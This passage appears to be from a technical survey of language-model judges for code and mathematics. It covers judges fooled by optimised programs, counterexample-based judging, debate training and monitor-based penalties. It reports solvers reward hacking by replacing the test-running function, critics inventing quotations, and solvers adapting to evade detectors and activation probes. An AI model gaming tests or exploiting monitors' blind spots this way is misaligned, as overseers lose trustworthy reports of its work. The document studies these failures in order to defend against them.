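Gozel describes a search that optimised code against a mistaken judge. For each of four small Python tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for twelve rounds, and the two best-scoring programs in each round seeded the next. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from the judge. The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, set up as recommended in the documentation for DeepEval, one of the eight frameworks.

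In one task, the program had to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The winning program contained a stray `+ 1`, so it also merged (1, 2) and (3, 4), which neither overlap nor touch. Opus found the line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. When Opus first committed to its own solution and compared every candidate with it, the number of such programs fell to zero in both runs.

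On a second task, parsing durations written as text, committing first made the results worse. High-scoring failures rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, across two runs each. Opus's own parser accepted malformed durations and passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks. In one run, the final programs also passed exactly two-thirds, but the evaluator scored them at 0.99. In the other, they passed 95.8%.

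Gozel proposes testing a judge beforehand by asking it to solve each task a few times, which cost pennies. Neither Opus nor the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ever solved the duration task, which was a correct sign that they would have trouble judging it. Haiku solved the interval task in all three attempts and was hardly fooled on it even under ordinary judging. Opus solved it only once in three attempts, although committing to its own solution before judging worked in both of its runs. Opus wrote that solution only once per run, so in a third run it might have committed to a wrong one.

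#### Shared errors

Hiding the candidate doesn't help if the judge tends to make the same mistake as the solver. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images. When a model solved the questions again without seeing its earlier wrong answers, it corrected only 8% of them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same developer or were individually more accurate. A strong judge may therefore solve more problems but share more of a strong solver's remaining mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), however, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made similar numbers of mistakes when checking coding agents' work against written criteria, but their mistakes overlapped by only 20.6% on average. Models might still share more mistakes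 when they write solutions than when they check work.

### Requiring an input that breaks the program

A judge may not need to solve the whole problem. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that on difficult mathematics problems, models were better at checking the steps of their own solutions than at getting those steps right. A judge of code can reject a program by finding one input on which it fails, and other software can then check that input.

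Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a judge called Arbiter to do this for programming-contest problems. Each case has four steps:

1. Arbiter reads the problem and the candidate program. It can run code, but has no official tests or reference solution.
2. It submits a verdict and an explanation. If it rejects the program, it normally adds a short script that prints an input.
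3. A separate system checks that the input obeys the problem's rules.
4. That system runs the candidate and a reference solution on the input. The counterexample succeeds if the candidate gives a wrong answer, crashes, or exceeds the time or memory limit.

Arbiter often needs only a slow but simple solution to find such an input. In one case, it compared a program with a brute-force version on 100,000 small random inputs, then timed the program on the largest input allowed.

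Deng and colleagues first rewarded only the verdict. Because 85% of the training programs were wrong, the judge could earn a high reward by rejecting almost everything. Its reward rose, but its validation accuracy stayed at 56–58% and it nearly stopped running code. In the final scheme, a correct rejection earns only 0.05, plus 0.75 if the judge also supplies an input that breaks the program. The remaining 0.2, for a total of 1, is split between a working script, a legal input and the right type of failure.

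The table shows results for 630 harder programs from the USACO 2026 contests, a third of them correct. The acceptance rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, running code | 61% | 21% | 46% |
| Arbiter (same model after training) | 67% | 7% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, not running code | 68% | 3% | 88% |
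| GPT-5.5, not running code | 80% | 4% | 92% |

Training cut false acceptances by two-thirds without making the judge stricter on correct programs. The two large commercial models still did better, even though they ran no code, so a strong judge can find many counterexamples by reasoning alone. Deng and colleagues did not test those two models with tools. Arbiter's output costs less than half a cent per program, compared with more than a dollar for Opus.

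Arbiter also found bugs that the official tests had missed. One accepted program used 0 to mean that no minimum had been set, but the problem allowed 0 as a minimum. Arbiter exposed the error with a 14-byte input.

A counterexample can prove a program wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove it right, so Arbiter's acceptances come with no evidence that anyone can check. A solver would learn to exploit false acceptances. Deng and colleagues tried an extra penalty for them in training. On the harder programs, this raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 78% to 81%, but lowered the share of correct programs that were accepted from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

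#### Selection and revision

Using Arbiter to select among 64 programs per LiveCodeBench problem, with one review of each program, raised the success rate of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen solver from 66.2% to 82.6%. Perfect selection would have reached 86.3%.

A judge can also be tested against a solver that rewrites its program until the judge accepts it, which gives the solver several chances to benefit from a mistake. In this test, Arbiter accepted 9.7% of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong programs, but only 2.7% of those by Qwen3.6-35B, the model Arbiter was trained from. These rates are still low, but nobody has trained a solver with Arbiter's verdict as the reward.

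### Searching for the tests that are missing

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search to strengthen test suites. It starts with contest programs that pass a dataset's tests but are known to be wrong. Its agent only has to find an input that proves a program wrong, not decide whether the program is correct.

The agent first tries to break the programs that will check its work. It sends illegal inputs and unusual legal ones to the input validator, to see whether it accepts any illegal inputs or rejects any legal ones. It tests the output checker with wrong answers that look right and correct answers that differ from the reference. Then it repairs whatever failed. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems.

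Next, the agent studies the target program and writes inputs to break it, such as inputs of extreme size or special cases the program doesn't handle. An attack succeeds if the input is legal and the standard solution handles it but the target fails. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the programs when it could reason first and 23.8% when it couldn't. Finding an input that breaks the program therefore depends heavily on the model's ability to reason about code, even though running the code determines whether the attack succeeds.

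With the successful inputs added, the tests for 1,000 ordinary contest problems rejected 96.3% of wrong programs, up from 85.7%, and accepted nearly the same share of correct ones. The inputs targeted wrong programs from the same dataset, so this rise may overstate how well they catch new mistakes. When Shi and colleagues used the strengthened tests to score models' solutions, success rates fell by 1.7 to 3.5 points.

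### Combining tests with a model's score

Both of these methods rely on a reference solution to confirm that a program has failed. A software issue under repair usually has none, and often no exact definition of a legal input. Jain and colleagues dealt with such issues in *R2E-Gym* by combining tests with the score of a judge that reads the agent's attempt. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The judge estimates each patch's probability of being correct, and only the highest-ranked patches stay in contention.
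2. The repository's existing tests eliminate patches that break more of the old behaviour than others do.
3. Each remaining patch scores one point for every newly generated test that it passes, plus the judge's probability.

The probability is at most 1, so it can hardly outweigh even one test and mainly breaks ties. Ties are common. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked incorrect ones. Arbiter avoids this problem by aiming its inputs at one program, while Jain and colleagues' testing agent wrote general tests for the issue.

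The judge's shortlist also limits the damage from bad tests. On a small number of issues, up to 10% of the generated tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. Removing the shortlist lowered the share of issues solved from 51.0% to 49.8%, and using the repository's existing tests without the generated ones lowered it from 51.0% to 47.4%. At least one of the 26 patches was correct for 64.4% of the issues, so even the full method missed many issues it could have solved by choosing a different patch.

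An agent's confident summary cannot override clear test failures, but it may still decide the result when the test results are tied. *LatentSift* (2026) combines the same two sources of evidence and aims to do so with fewer tokens.

### What running the code cannot settle

Tests of the changed function can miss a fault elsewhere in the program. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes an issue in Django that changed how the function `escape()` formats its output. The developers' tests checked only that output, although another function, `urlize()`, depends on it. A patch that fixed `escape()` but not `urlize()` passed every test.

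Stricter tests can reject correct code, so *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends measuring both how many wrong patches a strengthened test suite catches and how many valid alternatives it still accepts.

Execution also cannot settle what an unclear specification means. The judge in Gozel's interval task took (1, 2) and (3, 4) to be touching. If the same judge had written a test, it might well have expected (1, 4), and running the faulty program would have confirmed the misreading. Contest problems reduce this risk by stating exact input limits and having a reference solution, so Arbiter's results may not apply to ordinary software issues.

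Finally, a project needs more than correct behaviour. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The patches came from agents built between mid-2024 and late 2025, which had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would. Some patches may have contained bugs that the tests missed. But maintainers can also reject working code because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions, and running the code will not reveal either problem.

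## Critics, stronger judges and how a verdict is applied in training

A judge that can't solve a problem, or find an input that breaks a program, may still be able to check whether a mistake that another model points out is real. In debate, a training method based on this idea, a solver proposes an answer, a critic objects to it, and a judge that may be weaker than either decides whether to accept it. The critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the answer, which gives it an incentive to expose errors that the judge would otherwise miss.

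### Debate as a training reward

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a solver this way on competition-style mathematics. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training on a model's verdicts.) The solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

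Each attempt had four steps:

1. The solver reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. Six votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

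In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. Its approval kept rising, while the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. A solver trained on the correct answers peaked at 77.3%. Adding the critic closed about 45% ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6)) of the gap between the baseline and that solver.

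The 45% is rough because it divides a two-point gain by a gap of less than five points, and the upper end of that gap comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the sustained accuracy, since a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. But the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver to write solutions. Some of the delay in hacking may therefore come from slower training, and comparing against a baseline slowed equally would show how much.

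#### A weaker judge and an extra round

The experimenters also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, and the baseline solver then hacked it sooner. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's verdicts, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further. With that extra round, training against the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training against the ordinary judge with a critic alone. The extra round brought no gain with the ordinary judge.

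#### Keeping the critic honest

A critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew long and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this unless something restrains the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented it, though they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Even within the limit, the critic facing the weakened judge often invented quotations from the solution.

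The reward mattered more than the instructions. In one prompt, the experimenters told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because confirming them earned no reward. They also told the solver to give wrong answers, but training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak, with or without a critic.

Several simpler designs failed. When the judge chose between two solutions instead of assessing one, the solver hacked it faster than in the baseline. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the later decline steeper. A critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

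### Critics on code

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on code, although they did not train a solver on the verdicts. Their solvers wrote programs for 976 contest problems, and smaller models judged the programs without running them. The critic was free to agree with the solver. The researchers compared four formats:

- the program alone;
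- the program and the solver's defence of it, called "consultancy";
- the program and the critic's opening assessment;
- a full debate, in which solver and critic then argue over two rounds.

The table shows the share of wrong programs that each judge accepted, calculated from the published error rates and the solvers' success rates.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Program alone | With critic's opening | Full debate |
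|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 30% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 40% | 46% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 32% | 32% | 43% |

With the critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted less than half as many wrong programs and still accepted about 95% of correct ones. The critic didn't help the other two judges. With the full debate, Qwen3-4B accepted more wrong programs and more correct ones, so it became more lenient but no more accurate.

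Elasky and colleagues score judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores on correct and on wrong programs. Moving from consultancy to debate raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 by 14 points, but by only 7.3 under a simpler judge prompt. Two pairs of commercial models gained 14 and 16 points on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles.

#### When an objection helps

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps if it is better than the unaided judge at spotting wrong answers and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also did less checking when a critic was present. gpt-oss-20B did its own verification in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Claude Opus classified the transcripts, and nobody has compared its classifications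 with human ratings. Across the five pairs, the two conditions always held or failed together, so the results can't show which one matters more.

In one case, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right output was 1. The critic named that input, but gpt-oss-20B described a special case for 0 that the program did not contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. In another case, the Qwen3.5-35B judge worked through the sample inputs for a program that built trees and approved it. When the critic pointed out that a lower limit was wrong, the judge derived the right limit, tried a new input and rejected the program.

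Kenton and colleagues encountered the same obstacle when they trained a critic with the correct answers available. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

#### Test cases chosen by the participants

Checking doesn't help much if the judge uses test cases that are unlikely to reveal a fault. In 35–70% of the false acceptances on code, depending on the pair, the judge had worked through only test cases that the solver or critic had already given in the transcript. A solver usually gives cases that it predicts its program will pass, so these cases are the least likely to reveal a fault.

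Telling a judge that can't run code to construct its own test can make its verdicts less accurate. The original prompt required an independent trace and a concrete failing input before any rejection. Removing those requirements raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 under consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77. In a sample of its mistakes, the judge had been reporting nonexistent failures in correct programs. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because more of its verdicts became unreadable.

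Critics also objected to correct programs in 3–11% of all code cases, usually after tracing the program incorrectly. The rate on the puzzles was below 2%. Running the program on the critic's input would show that most of these objections are wrong, as it does in Deng and colleagues' system for checking counterexamples.

Faulty tests can also make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate appeared to raise a judge's false-positive rate from 30% to 90%. Elasky and colleagues attribute the increase to the benchmark's faulty tests. If the tests wrongly reject valid code, a judge that accepts the code is counted as fooled. Their audit, done mostly by language models, flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

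#### More rounds or a stronger judge

The later arguments added almost nothing on code. On 96% of problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge reached the same verdict after the full debate as after the critic's opening alone, and the full debate cost about 6 cents per problem instead of 2. This is consistent with Kenton and colleagues, who found that an extra round helped only with a deliberately weakened judge and during training.

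Using a stronger judge achieved much of what the critic did. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.80 when the judge saw only the program, and stayed at about 0.84 with the full debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt it shrank to 1.9, a difference that could be chance. A developer who can run a larger judge may therefore need the critic less, but no stronger judge is available when the solver is already the strongest model.

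### Penalising cheating during training

Training can also use a judge to look for cheating while unit tests reward correctness. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda studied how best to apply such a judge's verdicts. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems, using ten random seeds for each design. A response earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for containing code that compiled. A loophole in the environment let the solver replace the function that ran the tests. Without a judge, every run ended in reward hacking, which for most runs meant that responses using the loophole outnumbered correct ones.

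A response lost 3 points if the main judge, Qwen3-235B, gave it a suspicion score at or above a threshold. Most runs still ended in hacking, and the solver finished only slightly better at programming than it started. Solvers adapt to the judge that scores them, so a design has to be tested during training as well as on a fixed set of responses.

#### What a detector must achieve

The published rewards give a rough condition for when honest work pays. Let *s* be the share of problems that the solver solves honestly, C the share of cheats that the judge catches, F the share of honest responses that it wrongly flags, and *w* the penalty. On average, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − wF and a successful cheat earns 3.5 − wC. The honest attempt earns more if

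w × (C − F) > 3 × (1 − s)

The judge's discrimination, C − F, is the share of cheats it flags minus the share of honest responses it flags. With the usual penalty of 3 and a solve rate of 35%, about the level when hacking began to rise rapidly, discrimination must exceed 0.65 for honest attempts to earn more than cheats. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both cheats and honest responses has a discrimination of 0.80, and Wong and colleagues give the resulting rewards as about 1.25 for honest attempts and 0.8 for cheats. If the judge is right only 70% of the time on both, honest attempts earn 0.65 and cheats 1.4.

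Qwen3-235B started close to the threshold. On responses collected before the penalised runs, it caught 67% of cheats and flagged 3.5% of honest responses, so its discrimination (the first rate minus the second) was 0.64.

### Why random errors do less damage

Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, then compared them with the real detectors. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy limited hacking and preserved the solver's performance at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy.

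Suppose, for example, that a cheat earns 3.5 points, minus a 3-point penalty if the detector catches it. If the detector misses 10% of cheats at random, every cheat earns 0.8 on average, however it is written. Now suppose the detector still misses 10%, but all the misses share one recognisable style. Cheats in that style earn 3.5 every time, and all the others earn 0.5. Training makes that style more common, so the share of cheats caught falls from 90% towards zero, although the detector hasn't changed. Both detectors would catch 90% of a fixed set of cheats collected before training.

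The same holds for a judge that rewards correctness. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it is independent of the problem and the response once correctness is known, and systematic if it depends on some property of the response. With random errors, the average reward is the false-positive rate for a wrong answer and the true-positive rate for a correct one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the false-positive rate and leaves a signal proportional to the difference between the two rates. As long as that difference is positive, the errors weaken the signal but don't change its direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models noisy rewards with the same two rates, warns that AI supervision can add systematic bias as well as random noise.

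This limits what repeated voting can do. Kenton and colleagues' eight votes average out the judge's random disagreements with itself, but a wrong answer that fools the judge on every reading still gets all eight. Deliberately adding noise to a real judge wouldn't help either, because its systematic errors would remain. The simulated detectors are useful for comparison but impractical to use as judges, because they require the true labels.

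### Choosing how to apply the verdict

#### Penalty or screening

The trainer can screen out a flagged response instead of penalising it, so that the response has no influence on the reward comparison within its group. Screening puts less pressure on the solver to adapt, because a flagged response brings neither reward nor penalty.

Screening worked no better than a penalty with a language-model judge, but it helped more with a probe, a small classifier that reads the solver's internal activations. Screening with the probe stopped the solver from shifting its activations to avoid detection, although the solver still learned cheats that the probe had missed from the start.

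Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every successful cheat, but even this perfect screening failed in four of ten runs. A response counted as a cheat only if its program was wrong, so some responses that replaced the test function and also solved the problem stayed in and earned full marks. Training reinforced replacing the function, and no penalty discouraged it. A penalty or screen should therefore cover the forbidden action itself, whether or not the program works.

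#### How large a penalty

The researchers varied the penalty mainly in runs that used probes, setting it to half the reward for correct code, the same as the reward, or twice the reward. The smallest penalty didn't stop hacking at all. Larger penalties suppressed it better, but sometimes caused runs to collapse into responses that made no real attempt at the problem. This happened in 40% of runs when the penalty was set to twice the reward and grew in proportion to the probe's score for hacking.

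This can happen because false flags can make an honest attempt earn less than a trivial program. A trivial program that compiles and is never flagged earns 0.5. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns 1.55 on average before penalties. With a fixed penalty of 6 per flag, that average falls below 0.5 once the detector flags more than about 18% of honest attempts. With a penalty of 3, it falls below 0.5 once the detector flags more than 35%.

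*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports a similar failure in another experiment on code. Under one of its penalties, based on self-reports, the solver stopped submitting code in some runs, so the number of honest solutions fell. An audit that counted only cheating would have missed this. The paper finds the drop consistent with a penalty on honest code that exceeds the reward for passing, though results varied widely between seeds.

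#### Where to set the threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more cheating but also flags more honest work. Wong and colleagues recommend erring toward a lower threshold, because detectors that rarely flagged anything did little to prevent hacking. The trade-off can be steep, as it was for their code probe.

| Intended rate of false flags | Cheats caught on code | Honest responses flagged on code |
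|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 51% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 88% | 39.7% |

The intended rates came from other data, and the two looser thresholds flagged far more honest code than planned. A threshold therefore needs to be calibrated on the task where the detector will be used. Language-model judges are harder to adjust, because their scores cluster at a few whole numbers.

The condition for honest work to earn more reward than cheating is only a guide to this choice. By that condition, cheating should earn more with the loosest threshold and a penalty of 3, yet in at least one such run the solver never began to hack. Training can reinforce a cheat only after the solver produces one that earns a high reward, and a detector that flags most early cheats may prevent that.

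### Judge strength during training

A judge's accuracy before training predicted little about how well it would work as a penalty. Qwen3-235B classified 85.7% of the fixed set of responses correctly, and GLM 5.1, a more capable model, classified 85.2% correctly, with almost the same discrimination. After training against GLM, the solver solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen. The more capable of the four judges tested tended to lose less accuracy during training, but four judges are too few to establish a rule. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen but hurt GLM.

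The stronger judge would have caught less than its record suggests if it had been used only at the end. On responses from three solvers trained against Qwen, Qwen's accuracy fell by 43% and GLM's by 30%, although GLM was not used in that training. The mathematics results were similar: answers optimised against one judge also fooled others.

### Easier problems and more of them

The choice of training problems affects hacking even without a judge. Wong and colleagues built three training sets of equal size, on which the untrained solver succeeded 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. Without a judge, all ten runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easiest. Across all settings, hacking began about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and the solver's final performance on a common test set was four points higher. Doubling the length of training on the easiest set barely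 changed the results, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

A weaker detector is also enough to deter cheating on easier problems. With a penalty of 3, the detector's discrimination must exceed 0.80 for honest work to earn more reward than cheating at a 20% solve rate, but only 0.51 at a 49% solve rate. This doesn't explain why hacking was rarer on easier problems even without a detector. The likelier reason, which also underlies Lyu and colleagues' results, is that a successful cheat gains less when many of the solver's other answers to the same problem also succeed.

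The number of training problems may also matter. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their mathematics problems, hacking developed faster. Skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did, perhaps because a model can exploit the same weaknesses in a judge on many questions.

### The cost of suppressing hacking

Wong and colleagues combined a lower threshold, easier problems and a more capable judge in two tasks outside programming. In medical chat, where the loophole rewarded agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the combination cut hacking by 23 percentage points, to about the rate of a solver trained without the loophole, with no measured loss in performance. In biography writing, where inventing facts raised the reward for detail, it cut hacking by 86 points, but 32% of the claims in these biographies were supported, compared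 with 49% for a solver trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues conclude that none of their interventions fully removed reward hacking without reducing performance, and that better monitoring can't replace an environment with fewer loopholes.
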